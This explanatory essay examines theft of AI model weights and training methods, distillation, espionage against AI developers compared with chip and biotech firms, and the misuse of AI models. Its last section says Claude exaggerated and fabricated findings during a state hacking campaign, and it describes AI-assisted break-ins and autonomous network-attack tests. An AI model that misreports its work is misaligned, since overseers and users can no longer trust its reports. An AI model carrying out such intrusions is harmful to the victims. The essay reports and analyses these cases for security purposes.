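The model must then fit in the memory of the chips that run it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the 2-terabyte file would fill 25 of them. Each conversation needs additional memory, and H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a sensible minimum would be four servers, or 32 chips. If an H100 costs $30,000, those chips cost just under $1 million. A single server of eight newer B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would also be enough.

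Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, but calls the figure speculative. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, one chip would need about 5,200 years to repeat the training, and the thief's 32 chips would need more than 160. Even Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, would take the 32 chips about 14 years to train. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so the comparison with a one-trillion-parameter model is rough.

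The costs differ by about as much. In 2024 RAND cited reports that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The $1 million for chips would be little more than 1% of the GPT-4 figure. The most powerful models now require billions of dollars in investment, including infrastructure and staff, according to the Greek news site Protothema.

Published training costs can also understate what a thief saves, because whoever steals the weights benefits from the developer's earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excluded this earlier work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

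### What would stop the thief?

RAND's 2024 report also addressed how hard it should be to steal the weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government national-security specialists, and identified 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories mostly involve conventional computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, undermining access controls and bypassing them. The others are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual routes to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and placing spies as job candidates.

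RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system should be able to withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the resources that each level assumes:

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
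| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, with state support | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state support | Up to $1 billion |

RAND put insiders in the SL3 row, even though a disgruntled researcher has nowhere near $1 million to spend, because they already have access and defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. So a company can reach SL2 and still be exposed to the kind of theft in the Axios article.

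RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" withstand the attacker defined for its level, but only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. The experts disagreed more about the capabilities of states than those of ordinary criminals, so the upper levels are based on informed judgement rather than measurement. Security assessments reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to the states most interested in their models.

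The size of the file helps the defender. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. At SL4, the hardware itself limits how much data can leave the storage system. If that limit were one megabit per second, copying the 2-terabyte model would take 185 days instead of 4.4 hours, giving the security team much more time to notice. A limit on data transfer would not have stopped the Samsung engineer, who had 12 pages of handwritten notes.

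Training methods are more like those notes. Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop said some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Weights are therefore easier to use than methods but also easier to guard. But unlike a chip factory, an AI developer has to keep its models online for customers, so it can't simply disconnect them from the outside world.

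RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cited reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. A developer cannot recall weights once someone has copied them.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without breaking in or seeing the model's weights. It first trains its own model on ordinary data. Then it sends the more capable model many questions through the interface that customers use, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Those answers serve as worked examples that would have been expensive to produce otherwise.

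Distillation itself is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the Freeman Spogli Institute that her company permits some forms of distillation on its platform. She objects to "adversarial distillation", meaning unauthorised attempts to extract a model's abilities to build a competitor. American developers have accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale.

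A company that copies a model through distillation learns little about abilities that its questions didn't draw out, and it doesn't get the training data or the methods used to build the original. It also can't question a model that the developer hasn't released. Tarun Chhabra, who has Baker's role at Anthropic, said distillation keeps the copier behind the frontier. He put the American lead over China at six to nine months and thought it would be closer to 18 months without distillation.

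That 18-month figure warrants caution because Chhabra gave no calculation for it, and Anthropic wants the US government to act against distillation. Baker estimated the lead at around six months and said Chinese developers have enough talent to produce very capable models without copying. If she is right, distillation helps them somewhat but is not the main reason they are close behind.

Models copied from another model's answers often lack its safeguards too. Baker said copiers take the ability but leave out the "safety stack", the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. This makes sense, because a competitor who wants a good programming model has little reason to collect examples of refusals. Some protections, such as user monitoring, also run outside the model, so they would never appear in its answers. A thief who steals the weights gets any refusals the developer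 trained into the model, but he can try to train those out, and nobody monitors how he uses his copy.

Distillation already brings competitors fairly close to the models on sale, so stealing the weights of one may gain them only a few months. Stealing an unreleased model would gain them more. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that the theft of these internal models is the real risk. It also pointed out that a thief could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. But it exaggerated when it said Chinese developers could bypass American chip controls this way, because they would still need chips to train the smaller models and serve them to customers.

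### Does the thief have enough chips?

Chhabra told the Freeman Spogli Institute that a copier still needs chips: "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." He was talking about distillation, where the copier has to train a model as well as run it. Someone who steals the weights only has to run the model, which can take few chips. David Feith's middle estimate of smuggled chips in China is the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s, more than 20,000 times the 32 chips in the example. An intelligence service that wants a few copies for hacking or analysis could surely find that many.

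A company that wants to sell a stolen model to millions of people has a much harder problem, because the weights would spare it the cost of training but wouldn't supply the chips to serve customers. According to Chhabra, China's developers had trouble meeting demand for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 soon after releasing them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined.

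*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium and recommends that governments track the chips to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. It also recommends that developers secure their model weights. The worked example suggests that securing weights matters more against this kind of thief, because four servers would be much harder for inspectors to track than a data centre. Chip controls are better at limiting how widely a thief can use a model than at preventing him from using it at all.

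### How quickly does a stolen model lose its value?

A better objection is that AI models become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on this index. The 8-point gap was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On this measure, someone who steals a model on its release day has about four months before an equally good one is available for free.

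Open models lag further behind closed ones at hacking, which is probably what a hostile state would want a stolen model for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated this lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the open model GLM-5.2 with older closed models and found it four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

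Open models are also becoming good enough for serious work, so a hacker who can download one has less need to steal a better one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable tasks in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic rich. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack.

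But a few months can be long enough, because a government keeps the secrets its spies obtain with a stolen model in the first month, even after everyone else has caught up. Public comparisons also leave out the extra head start from stealing an unreleased model, because they measure from release. And the free alternative depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Kahl and Chhabra both thought the Chinese government might eventually restrict publication out of fear of losing control. A stolen model would then keep its advantage for longer.

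Stolen chip secrets tend to take longer to use than stolen AI models, but they also tend to stay useful longer. Chinese engineers were apparently still benefiting years later from the Samsung secrets that leaked in 2016, whereas model weights stolen that year would now be obsolete. A thief who wants a lasting advantage from AI models has to keep stealing new ones and risks getting caught each time.

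### Would the methods have spread anyway?

Theft of training methods matters less if competitors would soon have them anyway. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and some ideas become obvious once a product is on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, whose behavior showed outsiders the basic idea of working through a problem before answering. They say some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain valuable for years. A subtle training trick that leaves no trace in the model's answers is more likely to stay secret, so it is more worth stealing.

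"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. By this rough measure, a developer whose methods are a year ahead gets nearly three times as much out of the same chips. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its competitor's compute would need methods a little over two years ahead to make up the difference. Few secrets in this field are likely to last that long, so stolen methods can narrow the gap but probably can't close it.

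People who change jobs carry methods between chip manufacturers as well as between AI developers. AI is unusual because a developer's finished product fits on a portable drive and runs on a few dozen chips. Grotto's argument is right about that product, at least for a thief who wants to use it himself rather than sell it to millions of people. It is weaker for training methods, which take months and a lot of compute to apply, though a chip recipe is even harder to use without a factory. Axios's added point about biotechnology holds for medicines that are hard to manufacture, but not for a genetic sequence that is useful by itself.

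The thief's advantage is also temporary, and is largest before the developer releases the model. A spy agency that understood this would seek long-term access to a developer's systems rather than a copy of one model.

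## Are AI developers now the bigger espionage targets?

The best-documented theft from an AI developer is still Linwei Ding's, which Axios cited in March 2024. Ding has since been tried, partly acquitted and sentenced to prison. The FBI has also arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recorder in a conference room, and American intelligence agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. AI developers are more prominent targets than they were in 2024. But the prediction was that they would overtake chip manufacturers and biotechnology companies, so it also depends on what spies were doing in those industries over the same period.

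### What did Linwei Ding take from Google?

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its supercomputing data centres. The Wire China, which reported on his trial, describes a long job search through a recruiter in China. The search led to a video call in May 2022 with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up looking for a chief technology officer. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal account.

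According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the accused man copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The PDFs got past the software Google used to stop confidential data from leaving its network. The Samsung engineer who copied a recipe by hand had also moved the information into a new document that his employer wasn't tracking.

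Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. The secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The list includes no model weights. Google both designs chips and trains models, so the case could count as AI espionage, semiconductor espionage or both.

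His business plans show how much a thief needs besides stolen methods. He and Rongshu's chairman wanted to buy many Nvidia chips, build a supercomputer and raise $5 million to $8 million. Three leading investment firms met them, but none invested. One wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding then left Rongshu, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and got into the investment firm MiraclePlus's start-up programme. In November 2023 he stood on a stage in Beijing in front of a slide promising to replicate and upgrade Google's platform.

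Google's security team first became suspicious in early December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload, when it noticed that 66 files had gone to Ding's personal account. An investigator called him by video on 8 December, while he was in China. A colleague was scanning Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States to make it look as if he was at work, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). Ding told the investigator that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

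Three weeks later, somebody tipped Google off about the presentation in Beijing. Investigators then searched the logs of Ding's laptop and found hundreds of other files. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other thieves behave similarly but less blatantly. A more discreet engineer could have gone unnoticed for much longer. The known cases are probably not a fair sample of all thefts, because careless thieves are easier to catch.

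### Why did the espionage convictions fail?

Prosecutors first charged Ding only with stealing trade secrets. They added seven counts of economic espionage in February 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Economic espionage, unlike ordinary trade secret theft, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, and an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

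In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but left the seven theft convictions in place, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The jury had heard that Ding applied for a Chinese government talent programme and promised to help the country build world-class computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, months after the last upload in the case. The judge also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

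Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. This doesn't make the theft harmless, since he was raising money by promising to rebuild Google's system. But the case looks like many chip thefts, in which an employee wanted to start a company.

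On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge considered that too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal from Google, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint puts the fine at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. He is appealing.

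The US government still treats the theft as a security matter. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The sanctions, like the blacklisting of Fujian Jinhua, didn't depend on an espionage conviction.

Juries have also convicted people of economic espionage in industries that get less attention than AI. The US Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* describes the case of Ji Wang, who stole defence research from his employer and tried to use it to start a business in China. A few prosecutions are a poor basis for ranking industries as espionage targets, since counting only convictions for economic espionage in these two cases would put fibre lasers ahead of AI.

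### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and US permanent resident. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that, according to the Justice Department, he planted a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. His personal computer reportedly held hundreds of audio files, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings. One of those meetings was with representatives of a foreign government, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*.

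Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". Prosecutors have charged him under a federal law against secret recording, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and there is reportedly no evidence that he acted for one. A conviction on this charge wouldn't establish whom the recordings were for.

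If the allegations are true, the case is still worrying, because executives probably discuss in meetings many of the ideas that RAND's workshop participants feared could leak through conversation.

Some people in the field believe there are many more such insiders. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments for companies, said that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there", according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. But Watt gave no calculation, and he sells protection against the problem. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big developers. He may well be right, given how quickly these companies have hired, but one could suspect the same of large chip manufacturers, where courts have already confirmed that insiders stole secrets. Kash Patel, the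 FBI director, called protecting AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", which doesn't rank it above protecting chips.

### Is distillation a form of espionage?

The US government's broadest accusations are about distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an arrangement The Next Web called unusual. China has denied such accusations.

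In September the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI jointly warned that AI companies based in China were distilling the most capable American models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

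The three security agencies have access to intelligence that outsiders don't, so their agreement is good evidence that Chinese competitors want what American developers have. But the September warning was about companies, whereas the White House had accused China. A Chinese company that benefits from a theft isn't the Chinese government, and Ding's case failed because of that distinction.

Distillation is also hard to compare numerically with thefts from other industries. If one competitor sends a million questions through a thousand accounts, the developer could report one campaign, a thousand accounts or a million attempts. It also has to guess which heavy users are copying the model and which are ordinary customers. If it wants the government to act against its competitors, it has some incentive to report a high number.

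Chip makers and drug companies face something similar to distillation when a competitor buys a product and takes it apart. An engineer can photograph a chip's layers under a microscope, and a chemist can analyse a pill. People don't normally call this reverse engineering espionage, and nobody counts how often it happens. Distillation is often more deceptive, since the copier may hide their identity, but it also starts from a product the company sells. Counting distillation against AI developers while ignoring reverse engineering in other industries would almost automatically make AI developers the biggest targets. A fair comparison would include both or leave both out.

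### How well protected are the developers?

The assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's SL3 appeared in a Financial Times report in December 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at SL3 and well below what they would need to resist China, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

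This admission is more convincing than a critic's estimate because a company has little to gain from telling customers that it can be robbed. American officials have also said that both companies developed software that can break some of the encryption protecting banks and government secrets. If so, a hostile intelligence service has a reason to want their models, and the people guarding those models don't expect to keep such a service out.

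Rosen said better protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require developers to do more. Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and expert help.

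In the Department of Homeland Security's formula, all this concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds, not the number of attempts. It also doesn't show that developers are easier to steal from than chip manufacturers, because RAND designed its levels around model weights and there is no equivalent score for TSMC's process recipes or a drug company's cell lines.

The developers have been spending on security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a November summary of another Financial Times report, describes measures at three companies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and put a former FBI agent with nearly 24 years' service in charge of corporate security. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents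 need approval to visit the building that houses the company's main AI laboratory.

This is a big change from 2024, when John Carlin told Axios that some smaller AI companies hadn't thought about insider threats at all. Spending this much suggests that companies consider the threat real. But some of the spending makes up for years of neglect, so it doesn't show that AI developers now face more spies than companies that built their defences earlier.

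Anthropic gave more direct evidence in the documents for its stock-market listing, where it said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of this. Axios had warned about this tactic. Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, not just a conceivable danger of the kind companies tend to list in such documents. But it did not say how often this had happened, and a person who applies under a false name may be after a salary rather than secrets.

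### When more reports mean more vigilance

The New York Times interviewed more than 20 former law-enforcement officials, technology employees and security experts for an investigation in December 2026. In one case, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She said she came from a town near his and shared his love of climbing. He declined dinner, met her again the next day near his hotel, and reported her to Google's security team, which told him she was very probably a spy.

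A member of that team told the newspaper that suspected attempts to seduce or befriend employees for information had nearly doubled in a year, according to Key4biz. Many of them involved the AI division. This is one of the few figures that says anything about change over time at an AI developer, but it counts suspicions that employees reported:

reported approaches = actual approaches × share that employees notice and report

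Suppose spies make 100 approaches a year and employees report 20% of them. If training raises this share to 38%, reports rise from 20 to 38 even though the number of approaches hasn't changed. Some of the additional reports may also be about people who aren't spies.

Employees have had reason to become more suspicious. OpenAI has taught its staff about a spy who befriends a parent at a playground, and has reportedly told them to leave clothing with the company logo at home and wipe whiteboards after meetings. Anthropic and Google have issued similar warnings. The training may well be a response to a real increase in spying. If so, both numbers in the formula are rising, and the reports alone aren't enough to separate them.

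Most companies still prefer to keep quiet about espionage, according to Antena 3's *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii*, which draws on CNN's reporting. This is true in every industry, so it would change the ranking of targets only if some industries hid more than others. AI developers get so much press attention that a listening device in one of their meeting rooms makes news around the world, while similar spying on a small drug contractor might never reach the press.

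The investigation also covered a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of the software company Palantir on behalf of the Russian government. Investigators said the motive was Palantir's support for Ukraine. A count of "AI espionage" cases could easily include him, even though Palantir does not train leading general-purpose AI models and he was allegedly trying to frighten its staff rather than steal anything.

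### Chip makers are still targets

Spies targeted computer and chip companies long before they targeted AI developers. According to Antena 3, France's foreign intelligence service placed moles at IBM and Texas Instruments between 1987 and 1989 to help the French computer maker Bull. The FBI and CIA eventually discovered the moles, and the companies fired them.

According to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia in late 2026 after reports of his relationship with a customer whom American intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later, saying that senior US officials saw no national-security risk in his return. Nvidia has also been investigating whether it was the target of a foreign surveillance operation, though neither the company nor Huang has linked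 this to the relationship.

These suspicions don't establish that anyone obtained Nvidia's secrets, and Alfozan's case doesn't establish foreign espionage. But if his case counts as evidence that spies want AI secrets, the Nvidia affair counts as evidence that they still want chip secrets. The court cases over Samsung's and TSMC's secrets are stronger evidence than either.

### What do the official statistics count?

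The most useful American figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which helps protect companies and universities cleared to handle classified information. In the 2025 fiscal year, it identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreigners tried to obtain sensitive information or technology from them, about 7% more than the year before.

Unlike most figures on espionage, this one counts attempts as well as successful thefts. But it covers only organisations with a clearance, which excludes TSMC's factories in Taiwan, ASML's in the Netherlands, and biotechnology start-ups that have never worked for the Pentagon. It may also exclude most of an AI developer's commercial business.

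Sorting the incidents by technology would only partly help. If a foreign buyer tried to get the image-recognition software in a drone, the incident might count as AI, but the victim would be a defence contractor. An attempt to steal Google's chip designs might count as electronics, although Google is an AI developer. A table sorted this way could show that foreigners want AI technology from defence companies without showing how often they target AI developers such as OpenAI.

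The House Committee on Homeland Security has counted more than 60 Chinese espionage operations in the United States over four years, according to Antena 3's *Femei fatale fură secretele americanilor*. The figure isn't broken down by industry, and former officials think the real number is much higher. A breakdown would also be hard to interpret, because 60 cases spread over a dozen industries would leave about five for each. Eight cases in AI and five in chips, for example, wouldn't show that spies favor AI, because 13 cases would split at least that unevenly more than half the time if spies were equally likely to choose either industry.

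The White House says counterintelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025. Arrests can rise because there are more spies or because investigators are working harder. Political decisions could also change the number of prosecutions even if the number of spies stayed the same. For example, the Biden administration ended the Justice Department's China Initiative in 2022, after a series of mostly failed cases against academics, and the Trump administration later closed a task force that had brought technology-theft cases.

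Court cases also come late, as they did over Samsung's secrets. More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence. That delay alone would make chip makers look like the bigger targets in a comparison of convictions today.

An American commission on intellectual property has estimated that corporate espionage linked to China costs up to $600 billion a year. This figure is even less useful for ranking AI developers against chip makers and biotechnology companies, because it covers the whole economy and combines very different kinds of theft.

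### What would settle the question?

Nobody has shown that AI developers are bigger espionage targets than chip makers or biotechnology companies. Evidence since 2024 makes it quite plausible that spies now try harder to get into OpenAI or Anthropic than into almost any individual biotechnology company. The comparison with TSMC or Nvidia is less clear, and there is very little basis for comparing whole industries. The best-known cases of 2026 don't involve biotechnology, but that could be because reporters were looking elsewhere.

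A convincing count of thefts and attempts would separate those by foreign governments, competitors, and employees acting for themselves, with another category for cases where it is unclear who was behind them. These distinctions matter because the Ding and Tokyo Electron cases both involved highly sensitive technology, yet neither court found that a foreign government was behind the theft. The count would also need a rule for classifying companies such as Google that belong to two industries.

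A comparison of espionage against AI developers, chip makers and biotechnology companies should give totals as well as rates per company and per thousand employees. AI developers have added thousands of employees within a few years, so they might receive more approaches from spies because there are more people to approach. If the total rose while the rate per employee stayed flat, the increase would reflect company growth rather than greater interest in each employee.

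The hardest part is estimating the cases that nobody caught. Biologists have a method for counting fish in a lake that could help. Suppose companies' own security teams found 20 spies in an industry, the FBI independently found 15, and five of them were on both lists. The FBI found five of the companies' 20, or a quarter, so it has probably found about a quarter of all the spies:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

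The two lists contain 30 different people, so about 30 others would remain undiscovered. In practice the lists wouldn't be independent, because companies report many of their suspicions to the FBI, as Google did with Ding. This would put more names on both lists and make the estimate too low. Very discreet spies would also be missing from both. But if the method were about equally wrong for each industry, it could still show which one had the most spies.

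The FBI is the obvious organisation to try this count, since it investigates thefts from all three industries and could publish totals without naming victims. A count going back to 2019 would also provide the missing baseline for Gregory Allen's forecast.

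## What harm can AI developers' own systems do?

AI developers could be dangerous even if nobody stole anything from them. Anyone with a customer account can try to misuse a model. AI agents, which are models that can run programs and use websites, can also do damage that nobody asked for. There are now documented cases of both, though most of the evidence comes from the developers.

### Spies and criminals with customer accounts

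In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to break into other organisations. The company blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The hackers chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

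That percentage measures work rather than damage. A handful of break-ins would not be unusual for a state hacking group, and Anthropic did not estimate what the victims lost. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. But Claude still saved them time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the person supervising it spent five to 20 minutes. Even if Claude took only two hours and the supervision took 20 minutes, one person could run six such jobs at once.

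Governments can afford to hire hackers, so the cheap labour AI provides probably matters more to criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including several break-ins in which Claude was used by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so some of these break-ins would have happened without Claude, but nobody knows how many.

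The same uncertainty applies to a Russian campaign in the report. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, the group that three governments accused of targeting vaccine developers in 2020. The hackers went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The victims suffered a serious loss, but APT29 was already very good at espionage long before it used Claude.

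Anthropic also found six groups or individuals using Claude for conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude instead of human software engineers to write guidance software, and test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed. A researcher in China built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

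Most of these details come from Anthropic alone. The company can see how people use Claude, but it also has an interest in looking vigilant and making its models look powerful. Microsoft's description of the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026 gives one part of the account some outside support. A separate Anthropic study covered 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That total excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch, and it counts a single fraudster the same as a state hacking group.

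### How well can AI models attack a network?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In one test, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

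Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes would be unsurprising if the true success rate were anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But an attacker often needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in five attempts = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Mythos Preview's chance of success would probably be lower on a real network, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is still worrying because many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

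The models are also improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that they completed nearly all of the longest tasks, leaving AISI's tests too easy to measure them properly.

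Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release didn't cause a catastrophe. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but much weaker evidence against a rise in ordinary thefts, which could happen without anyone noticing a sudden change. Safeguards may also have helped prevent a catastrophe.

### The warning about encryption

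On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of sensitive American government networks to move to stronger encryption faster. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, protects bank transfers as well as military messages.

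In a joint statement with two other agencies, however, the NSA said the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems. That is more cautious than other officials' claim that OpenAI and Anthropic can already break some of the encryption in use. The agencies didn't identify the affected systems. An official declined to name the companies but said the warning was not about a highly theoretical finding that Anthropic had published the same week. Without technical details, outsiders can't tell how far apart the two accounts are.

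Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual". Urgency makes sense even if nobody can read the data yet, because spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already doing this. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca explains when it becomes a problem:

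years the data must stay secret + years needed to upgrade > years until someone can break the encryption

When a file must stay secret for 15 years and upgrading its encryption takes five, the file is at risk if anyone can break the old encryption within 20 years. A card payment from last week is much safer because hardly anyone will care about it by then.

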